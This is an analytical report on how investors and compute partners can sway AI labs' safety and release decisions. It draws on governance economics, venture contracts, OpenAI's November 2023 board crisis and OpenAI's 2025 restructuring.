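Investors can influence a company by selling, or threatening to sell, only if their shares sell easily and the company's managers care about the price. Private companies often restrict sales of their stock, and Anthropic has had a public share price only since November 2026. Investors who learn of failed safety tests in confidence generally can't lawfully trade on the information. *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* (Dasgupta and Piacentino, 2015) found that professional fund managers' threats to sell are less credible because they compete for clients' money, and a sale can look like an admission that buying the shares was a mistake.

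Some evidence suggests that exit also works in practice. In 2001 American exchanges began quoting prices in cents rather than fractions of a dollar, which made shares easier to trade and so made companies more valuable. Edmans and Holderness report that the increase was larger at companies with blockholders, especially where managers held more stock. The exit models predict this pattern, but the finding is about company value rather than any particular kind of decision.

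### Whoever has the information

An investor may have votes and shares to sell but be unable to judge whether a model is safe. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why people in this position often approve whatever their subordinates propose. Formal and real control in this report correspond to formal and real authority in that paper.

In the model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to choose among several projects. An agent, such as the board's managers, investigates them and recommends one. Some projects would be very harmful, so a principal who hasn't studied them will either accept the recommendation or do nothing. If the two parties' interests are reasonably close, accepting is better, and the agent has real authority without any formal right to decide.

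Let B be the value to the principal of its own favourite project, and a the fraction of that value it can expect from the agent's favourite. The principal learns enough to choose for itself with probability p, and the agent with probability m. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

B × [p + (1 − p) × m × a]

Suppose B is 100, a is 0.8, p is 20% and m is 90%. The principal makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves the agent's in another 72%, which gives it an expected value of about 78. If it rejected every proposal it didn't understand, it would get only 20.

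Closer supervision can make the result worse, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate. If the principal raised p to 60% and m fell to 45% in response, the expected value would drop to about 74, before subtracting the expense of the principal's extra research. Aghion and Tirole also show that agents gain real authority when the principal has too many matters to deal with, when decisions are urgent, or when several principals share the benefit of stepping in. A lab with many investors and a release planned for next week meets all these conditions.

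This suggests that an investor with a veto over a lab's releases would seldom use it against the advice of the lab's safety staff, as long as it trusted them. The model also gives a reason not to grant such a veto. An agent whose interests differ from the principal's shares less information when it fears being overruled. A lab that expected an investor to push for early release would therefore have a reason to withhold worrying test results.

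The model fits AI labs poorly in two ways. First, doing nothing has a known value of zero in the model, but holding back a finished AI system costs a lab money every month. An investor can see that cost in the accounts but can't see the harm that a delay prevents, so it may push for release out of ignorance, whereas the model's uninformed principal would defer. Second, some compute partners have relevant expertise. Google trains its own large AI systems and has staff who could understand another lab's safety tests, although it would still need to see them.

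### What venture investors put in their contracts

Investors who can't follow every decision can negotiate rights in advance. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines how often they do so, using contracts collected from 14 American venture capital firms. The contracts cover 213 investments in 119 young companies. Most of the deals date from 1996 to early 1999, and the median investment was $4.5 million. Kaplan and Stromberg already knew the 14 firms, so the sample isn't random, but more than 100 venture firms invested on the same terms.

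The contracts divided money, board seats and votes separately, and control was divided differently from money. Investors typically had a claim to about half of a company's value, founders to 30%, and employees and others to the rest.

| Who had a majority | Investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Votes, if founders met all their targets | 53% | 24% | 24% |
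| Votes, if founders met none | 69% | 12% | 19% |

When neither side had a board majority, outside directors accepted by both had the deciding votes. Investors were more likely to have a majority of shareholder votes than of board seats, which could let them block matters that the contract reserved for shareholders, such as large acquisitions or new financing. The figures overstate what any one investor could do, because Kaplan and Stromberg counted all the venture firms in a company as a single holder, and the median company had four.

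Many contracts shifted control if the company did badly. Voting control could change hands in 18% of the financings, and investors could gain control of the board in a similar proportion. In one financing, investors would take voting control if profits fell below an agreed figure. In about 15%, investors provided only part of the money at the start, and the rest depended on later results or actions. If an AI lab agreed to terms like these, a safety delay that cut its revenue could give investors more control.

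Such rights usually end when a company succeeds. In 95% of the financings, the investors' special shares would automatically become ordinary shares if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid. These percentages don't carry over to AI labs, because a company raising billions of dollars from competing investors can bargain for better terms than a start-up seeking $4.5 million.

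### Investors who are paid first

In all but one of the financings, venture investors would be paid before the founders if the company closed. This priority can change which decisions an investor prefers. Suppose investors are entitled to the first 60 of a company's value and ordinary shareholders to the rest. A buyer offers 60. If the company stays independent, it is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20.

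Staying independent is worth 90 on average, so it is better for the owners as a group. But the investors prefer a sale, which would pay them a certain 60, because independence would pay them either 60 or 20, an average of 40. Ordinary shareholders would get nothing from the sale and an average of 50 from independence. By the same reasoning, investors with priority claims might oppose a risky model release that could ruin a lab. They might also oppose a long delay if it threatened money they could already collect.

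A Delaware court considered this conflict in the 2013 Trados case. Trados's directors had sold the company, which made translation software, for $60 million in 2005. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan that rewarded them for a sale. Preferred shareholders, who were entitled to the first $57.9 million, received the remaining $52.2 million. Ordinary shareholders received nothing, and one of them sued.

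The judge found that six of the seven directors had conflicting interests or weren't independent, in some cases because they also worked for the venture funds. The business judgment rule therefore didn't protect them, and they had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. The judge criticised them for hardly considering the ordinary shareholders, but still ruled in their favour. Trados had no realistic prospect of growing enough to make the ordinary shares worth anything, so zero was a fair price.

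A director who favours investors with priority claims thus risks strict review in court, but may still win. The duty the court enforced also protects ordinary shareholders' money, but it doesn't help them oppose a release that is profitable and unsafe.

### Suppliers and customers that own each other's shares

A compute partner can pressure a lab through hold-up, which financial investors cannot do. *Does Lender Monitoring Spill Over into Supply Chain Contracts* gives the usual example, in which a buyer adapts its products to one supplier's goods and the supplier then raises its prices. A lab that writes its software for one company's chips takes a similar risk. Fear of hold-up can do damage even if hold-up never happens, because firms that expect it may avoid investing in the relationship at all.

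Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, checked whether the customer owned shares in the supplier in more than 10,000 customer-supplier pairs. Customers were more likely to own shares where contracts couldn't cover everything that mattered, or where the supplier had trouble raising money. Relationships lasted significantly longer when the customer owned shares. Minnick and Raman (2014) cite the same work as finding that customers with shares in a supplier more often had a seat on its board.

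Allen and Phillips (2000), in *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, studied companies in which another company held a long-term block of shares. Share prices, investment and operating profits rose most where the two companies also had an alliance or traded with each other, especially in industries that, like AI, do a lot of research.

Companies may buy shares in partners they already expect to keep, in which case the shares wouldn't be what makes the relationship last. Freeman's *Overlapping Ownership Along the Supply Chain* has better evidence on cause, from a slightly different situation in which customers and suppliers had the same institutional shareholders. Freeman used mergers between financial institutions, which created shared owners for reasons unrelated to the trading partners. Relationships with shared owners lasted longer, and the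 effect was stronger where the risk of hold-up was more severe.

These findings make it seem less likely that a supplier with a stake will exploit a lab, but Fee and colleagues studied customers that own part of their suppliers, whereas most compute partners are suppliers that own part of a customer. A long relationship may reflect cooperation, or it may mean that one side can't leave. None of the four works tests whether an owner changed a particular decision by its trading partner.

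### When a threat to withhold compute is credible

Without direct evidence, we can still ask whether a supplier would carry out a threat. Suppose a compute partner that owns 15% of a lab threatens to cut off the lab's chips unless it releases a delayed model. The cutoff would reduce the lab's value by 40, so the partner would lose 6 on its shares. It would also lose 6 in sales, for a total cost of 12. Getting the model released would be worth 3 to the partner.

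If the lab refuses, the partner loses nothing by backing down but loses at least 9 by cutting off supply, even if the lab then gives in. The partner should therefore back down, and a lab that knows these figures can ignore the threat. The partner's shares weaken the threat, because without them it would lose only 6 from a cutoff.

The partner could instead withhold only a tenth of the capacity. If its losses fell in proportion, it would lose 1.2. That is worth doing if the lab has more than a 40% chance of giving in, because 40% of the 3 at stake is 1.2. If the lab would lose 5 from an early release, it should give in only if it would lose more than 5 from the missing capacity. A lab that can buy replacement capacity can hold out, but one with no spare chips before a large training run may not be able to.

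Reputation could also make a costly threat worthwhile. Suppose the partner loses 9 by punishing one lab, and afterwards wins 3 in every later dispute without a fight. It recovers its loss after three disputes. If there is one dispute a year indefinitely, and the partner values money a year from now at a fraction δ of money today, the later gains are worth

3δ / (1 − δ)

This is more than 9 if δ is above 0.75. Most companies value next year's money more highly than that, so the reputation would be worth the loss if disputes really came so regularly. But a cloud company also needs customers to see it as reliable. If others left because it had cut off a lab over a release date, it could lose far more than 9.

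A partner with its own AI models might win some of the customers the lab loses, which would reduce the partner's losses from withholding compute. A firm supply contract increases those losses, because the partner would owe damages for breaking it. Threats are therefore more believable when they concern capacity the partner hasn't yet promised, and a lab that needs more chips every year regularly has to ask for such capacity.

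## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor and only cloud supplier. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

Much of what outsiders know about those five days comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, its leaders and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the lab's charitable purpose. On May 18, 2026, a jury rejected the claim, which *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) values at $150 billion. The case concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises Musk said they made to him and whether Microsoft had knowingly helped,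 so the verdict doesn't settle who or what reversed Altman's dismissal.

Musk's lawsuit made emails, text messages and sworn testimony public. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warns that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI had the opposite incentive, to play down Microsoft's influence.

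### What Microsoft held

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in return for an exclusive licence to the lab's technology and a claim to as much as $92 billion of its profits. These figures are from Gonzalez Rogers (2026), *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the main pretrial ruling in Musk's case.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it no say over who ran the company. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority later examined the contracts and found, in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), that Microsoft could not appoint a director to the nonprofit or the subsidiary, and that its votes as an investor covered only the usual financial protections. GeekWire's list of decisions that needed Microsoft's approval includes changes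 to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of a chief executive.

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. A Microsoft nominee would have been the seventh director, so the four who dismissed Altman would still have had a majority. The nominee might have warned Microsoft in advance, though the four could have acted without the nominee, as they did without Altman and another director.

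### Five days

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not. Sutskever joined these three in a 4–0 vote to dismiss Altman, according to the Piedmont Exedra (2026). If Altman and Brockman had voted against the dismissal and any one of the four had joined them, the vote would have been tied.

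On Thursday night the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, California time, they told Altman and published the decision. The only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as a director, and Brockman quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers had resigned by that night.

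Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. The board itself gave Microsoft no notice. In an email that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." By evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella also sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promising to support him "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of its 770 employees. That would be enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised but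 hadn't yet earned.

Murati was trying to get Altman and Brockman reinstated, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team.

The staff letter followed on Monday. In it, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The signatories, who included Sutskever, wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

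With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members and needed three for a majority, so after Sutskever changed his mind, at least two others still had to give way. On Tuesday the two sides agreed on a board of three: D'Angelo, who stayed on; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, who became its chair. Altman returned as chief executive, but the departing directors won some concessions. He did not regain a board seat until 2024, and he accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal.

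### Why the directors acted

The directors had more reasons for dismissing Altman than they published. Sutskever had written a report at other board members' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. The board relied partly on this report. Sutskever testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

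Toner and McCauley said in depositions that nobody told them in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that they learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was less surprised, but thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting its mission. Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

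Murati's testimony comes closest to describing a safety decision. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and, as Stokel-Walker notes, attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The reviewers worked for a board whose members Altman had proposed, so their finding calls for some caution. It is still plausible, because none of the directors' published accounts describes a dispute over whether to release a particular model in November 2023.

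The board's trust in the chief executive is hard to separate from safety. Directors who don't run tests depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a model's risks. If they can't believe what they are told, they can't properly oversee safety. Replacing the chief executive also affects later releases, whatever the board's reason.

### Microsoft and the choice of new directors

On November 21, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Most of the names were blacked out when GeekWire first reported the messages. The version shown at trial, which GeekWire described in a later article, revealed many of them.

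| Person discussed | Response at Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected, and Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested Gordon, and Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called Johnson "great" | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers | Smith found Summers "too risky" | Appointed that night |
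| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed in March 2024 |

Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. GeekWire separately reported his testimony that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them because neither Microsoft nor, by then, Altman had a vote on directors.

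GeekWire likened Microsoft's role to a "shadow veto". The outcomes only partly support that. Neither of the people Nadella opposed joined the board, but it is unclear whether either would have if he hadn't objected. Summers was appointed despite Smith's doubts. When Altman proposed the final three and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", Nadella asked to phone Summers. Altman's question suggests that he wanted Microsoft's consent, or at least didn't want to proceed against its wishes. The outgoing directors had to agree, however, and the messages don't show what they would have accepted.

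The choice of directors was a safety decision, and Microsoft used its influence over that choice to keep out people with ties to its competitors and to find directors who would keep OpenAI stable. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep it from blowing up.

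### Which pressure reversed the decision

The directors faced four kinds of pressure over the weekend. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. It also controlled the computers OpenAI ran on and still held money it had promised the company. Other investors wanted Altman back, and employees stood to lose a chance to sell their shares.

The evidence is strongest for the job offer. Nadella told the jury that he wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He hoped to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's lab, xAI. He said in his deposition that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that it would be worse if they all left for competitors.

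Whatever Nadella intended, the offer changed the position of OpenAI's employees. People who resign in protest usually scatter to different employers and give up their unvested shares. Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees a way to stay together and was prepared to match those shares. Microsoft could also withstand the loss of OpenAI. After Altman's dismissal, Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability", as quoted in The American Bazaar. A compute partner that can keep using a lab's technology has less to lose from the lab's collapse, so its threats are more credible.

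The offer would not have been enough on its own. If most employees had supported the board, OpenAI would have lost Altman, Brockman and some researchers and carried on without them.

Microsoft could have done far more damage through its control of OpenAI's computing power. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres, and that a worldwide shortage of AI chips made it hard to move elsewhere. It wrote that Nadella could threaten to cut off access and withhold the next instalment of funding. Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, alleges that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had committed. Part of that commitment was in cloud credits, which OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's services.

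If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off completely, the directors would probably have had to give in. But no Microsoft executive threatens to do so in the messages and testimony that GeekWire and the trial reporters describe. Nadella testified that he was assuring Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and many of those services used OpenAI's models. A cutoff would have broken that assurance and exposed Microsoft to a claim for breach of contract. Holding back an instalment would have harmed Microsoft less, but it would have taken longer than five days to hurt OpenAI. The directors may have feared either step even without a threat. Sutskever, the only director whose reasons for reversing his position came out in detail at the trial, didn't mention such a fear in the reported testimony.

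The other investors had little leverage. They had no governance rights, as Fortune (2023) explained the day before the reinstatement, although they could lobby in public or private and perhaps withdraw future funding. Some considered suing, but they would have had a weak case because OpenAI had said when it announced its for-profit arm in 2019 that its mission would come before investors' returns. Even together, they could not have reversed the decision in a few days without the staff or Microsoft.

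One of them, Thrive Capital, was also preparing to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave employees with shares a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Nobody has separated this motive from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, because all three would lead an employee to sign the same letter. Money can't explain every case, since Pachocki and the researchers who left on Friday resigned before Microsoft had offered to replace anything they gave up.

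The share sale alone would have given employees a reason to complain but not to leave, since leaving would have meant forfeiting some of the shares they hoped to profit from. Their threat to leave became credible once another company was ready to compensate them for the loss. Competitors might have hired many of them anyway, though probably not all and not within days.

The pressure that succeeded therefore came from employees who were willing to leave and an investor who made it easy for them to leave. Sutskever's testimony is consistent with this. Asked why he had reversed himself, he said he feared that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

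### Overruled by investors or abandoned by staff

According to California Insider, Musk's side told the jury that Microsoft had "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI and helped engineer a "coup" against the board. Some of the evidence is consistent with growing commercial pressure. Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach a revenue target of $100 million to keep Microsoft investing. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that sooner was best.

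The aftermath also suited people who wanted OpenAI to move faster. Toner and McCauley left the board at once. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded its Superalignment Team, which had studied how to control extremely powerful AI. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of their mission as they saw it. Even if these changes suited an investor, they don't prove that the investor caused them.

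The competing account is that the directors failed to explain the dismissal and lost their employees' support. Nadella spoke to board members but never got a more specific reason than the one in the public statement, and he called the affair "amateur city". On Sunday morning Scott could still give colleagues only a "best understanding" of what had happened, in an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Scott thought that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues. The directors had Sutskever's report but did not share it. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting the people who had given evidence, but employees had to decide whether to back a popular chief executive without seeing any examples of what he was accused of.

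The board picked Murati to run the company, and she later said under oath that Altman had misled her about a safety review. She still spent her two days in charge trying to bring him back. If the directors couldn't keep her support, they had little chance of winning over hundreds of employees who knew less.

The order of events supports this second account. Researchers began resigning on Friday, and Scott's description of mass loyalty to Altman seems to date from before Nadella's public offer on Sunday night. Microsoft then made the revolt much stronger and had a say in who took over, but it didn't start the revolt. Microsoft might have had far less effect in a dispute where the lab's staff agreed with the board, such as one over a delay that the safety team had recommended and explained.

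### The observer seat

Microsoft gained one new right from the crisis, a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI announced the seat on November 29, 2023, after reports that Microsoft would get no place on the board (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*). Microsoft had pushed for the seat, according to Axios's *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

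An observer could not have stopped Altman's dismissal, but the observer seat did address Microsoft's other problem that November, which was learning of the decision only minutes before everyone else. Someone who attends meetings and receives the directors' papers would often see a conflict coming, unless the directors met in private.

Microsoft kept its observer seat for about seven months. It gave up the seat with immediate effect in a letter of July 9, 2024, citing "significant progress" by the new board and writing that its "limited role as an observer" was no longer necessary. Regulators were then scrutinizing partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs, and the move was probably meant to reassure them, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024). The CMA had opened its investigation in December 2023 because of Microsoft's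 possible part in Altman's return.

Both explanations may be true, and Microsoft lost little by giving up the seat. Its contracts still provided for regular contact between senior decision-makers at the two companies, and its executives could still text Altman.

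## OpenAI's profit claims and its 2025 restructuring

Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and their claims on OpenAI's profits were capped. From 2024, new investors offered money on condition that OpenAI replace those capped claims with ordinary shares, which it did in October 2025. The nonprofit kept its power to choose the directors, which the first version of the plan would have ended. That power matters far more for safety decisions than the change to investors' claims.

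### The capped profit

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and that it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) made OpenAI extremely profitable, most of the money would serve the public.

Investors also stood in a queue. In January 2023 Fortune reported this order of payment:

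1. OpenAI's first investors get their original capital back.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft then takes 49% until it reaches $92 billion. Employees and other investors take another 49% until they reach about $150 billion, and the nonprofit gets the remaining 2%.
4. When a group reaches its limit, its share of later profits passes to the nonprofit.

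OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps even when it abolished them, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee. This example therefore uses reported figures and assumes that the first investors already have their capital back, that the other 25% in step 2 goes to employees and other investors, and that all payments count towards the limits. Microsoft would recover its $13 billion once OpenAI had paid out $17.3 billion, since it receives 75%. The table continues from there, in billions of dollars.

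| Total profits paid out | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 53.5 | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| 178.6 | 92.0 (limit) | 83.3 | 3.2 |
| 314.6 | 92.0 | 150.0 (limit) | 72.6 |
| 1,000 | 92.0 | 150.0 | 758.0 |

Under the terms before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing from a moderately successful OpenAI and most of the money from a hugely successful one. The restructuring replaced those terms with ordinary shares, which divide profits in proportion to ownership. With the stakes of October 2025, and ignoring later share issues, $1 trillion in profits would bring Microsoft $270 billion and the nonprofit $260 billion. On these figures, the nonprofit loses from the exchange if OpenAI's lifetime profits exceed about $327 billion, and Microsoft gains if they exceed about $341 billion. Below $341 billion,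 Microsoft would have done better under the old terms, which put it among the first to be paid.

The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit before the restructuring, and estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. That figure is plausible if investors' very high valuations of OpenAI are right. But the caps on investors' profits may have been less restrictive than they seemed. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which over a couple of decades would have left little for the nonprofit.

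### Reasons to want speed or caution

Suppose OpenAI has finished a powerful model. If it releases the model now, there is a 70% chance that the company eventually pays out $1 trillion and a 30% chance that an accident ruins the company and it pays out nothing. If OpenAI first spends a year making the model safer, it will certainly pay out $400 billion. The table shows each holder's average payout in billions of dollars, first under the reported caps and then under ordinary shares.

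| Holder | Capped claims: release now | Capped claims: delay | Ordinary shares: release now | Ordinary shares: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 64 | 92 | 189 | 108 |
| Employees and other investors | 105 | 150 | 329 | 188 |
| Nonprofit | 531 | 158 | 182 | 104 |

With capped claims, investors prefer the delay. They reach their caps either way unless the company fails, so they can only lose by gambling on releasing the model now. The nonprofit has the strongest financial reason to gamble because the caps leave it most of the upside, but its directors have a legal duty to its mission, not its income. With ordinary shares, everyone has a financial reason to release the model now.

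A profit cap makes investors cautious only if they expect to reach it. If OpenAI were likely to pay out no more than $100 billion in total, Microsoft would receive 49 or 75 cents of each additional dollar paid out under the old terms, compared with 27 cents from ordinary shares. The old terms would then have given Microsoft more reason to hurry than ordinary shares would. OpenAI was far from such profits in 2023, so the caps probably did little to restrain anyone at the time.

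Even an investor who is sure to reach a fixed cap would prefer to reach it sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $92 billion paid a year late is worth about $84 billion today. But if the cap rises by 20% in that year, the payment becomes $110 billion, worth about $100 billion today, so the investor gains by waiting.

The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this deadline could bias the nonprofit towards faster releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. If those rights are mainly the warrant, it makes up only about a sixth of the Foundation's interest in the company. The directors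 also don't personally receive any of it, which further weakens the incentive.

### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the new investors gave it two years to restructure. Reuters reported that investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price if OpenAI missed the deadline, but The New York Times reported that their investment would instead turn into debt.

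SoftBank put far more money at stake in March 2025, when it committed up to $40 billion, part of which it planned to have other investors provide. It disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank had no vote on OpenAI's directors and no right to order a change in its legal form. But it could withhold up to $20 billion if OpenAI kept its old form, while OpenAI was trying to buy as much computing power as it could.

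Investors had real control over the restructuring, even though they had no formal power to decide it. OpenAI's managers also wanted to restructure, so the investors' conditions may have changed the timing more than the direction, but they certainly made it expensive to abandon the plan.

The conditions didn't require OpenAI to end nonprofit control, or at least the investors didn't insist on it. When SoftBank reportedly approved its remaining $22.5 billion in October 2025, OpenAI had been saying for five months that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The investors needed ordinary shares without caps on returns, which OpenAI could give them without letting them elect any directors.

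### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science, with only the powers of a minority shareholder. Shareholders would presumably have elected the corporation's directors, which would have given them an indirect say over every release.

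Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review on October 9, 2024, after news reports about the conversion. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets there. Either attorney general could have sued to stop the transaction, and a long lawsuit could have pushed OpenAI past its investors' deadlines.

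Outsiders gave the two officials arguments and public support. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, former OpenAI employees were among those who signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build it, and that the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public by giving up control.

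On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, it still told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

The two states' influence on the reversal is well established. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

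The former employees' influence is harder to measure because Jennings had started work six months before their letter, though a later demand is easier to trace. In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain objected that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless its certificate of incorporation imposed one. The certificate filed in October did so for safety and security matters, but not for the rest of the business. *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the letters, called that provision one of two "silver linings" in the result.

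OpenAI's managers had their own reason to keep some nonprofit control. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. A nonprofit that appoints every director can protect the existing leadership from investors as well as protect the public.

Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, because its contract with OpenAI required its approval for structural changes. It consented and received uncapped shares and new licence and cloud terms. Investors thus had a large part in deciding that OpenAI would restructure, but the states had most of the say over who would appoint the directors afterwards.

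### What the two states required

Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. It left the Foundation with about 26% of the shares, Microsoft with 27% and everyone else with 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N shares are almost the reverse, since they generally carry no vote.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs its written approval to:

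- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or most other stock that votes on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder

The Foundation has to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. It may choose to give up its Class N stock, so its control is not permanent.

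Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial returns against other interests, but the agreement requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. A director who voted for an early release to please Microsoft would violate the company's charter.

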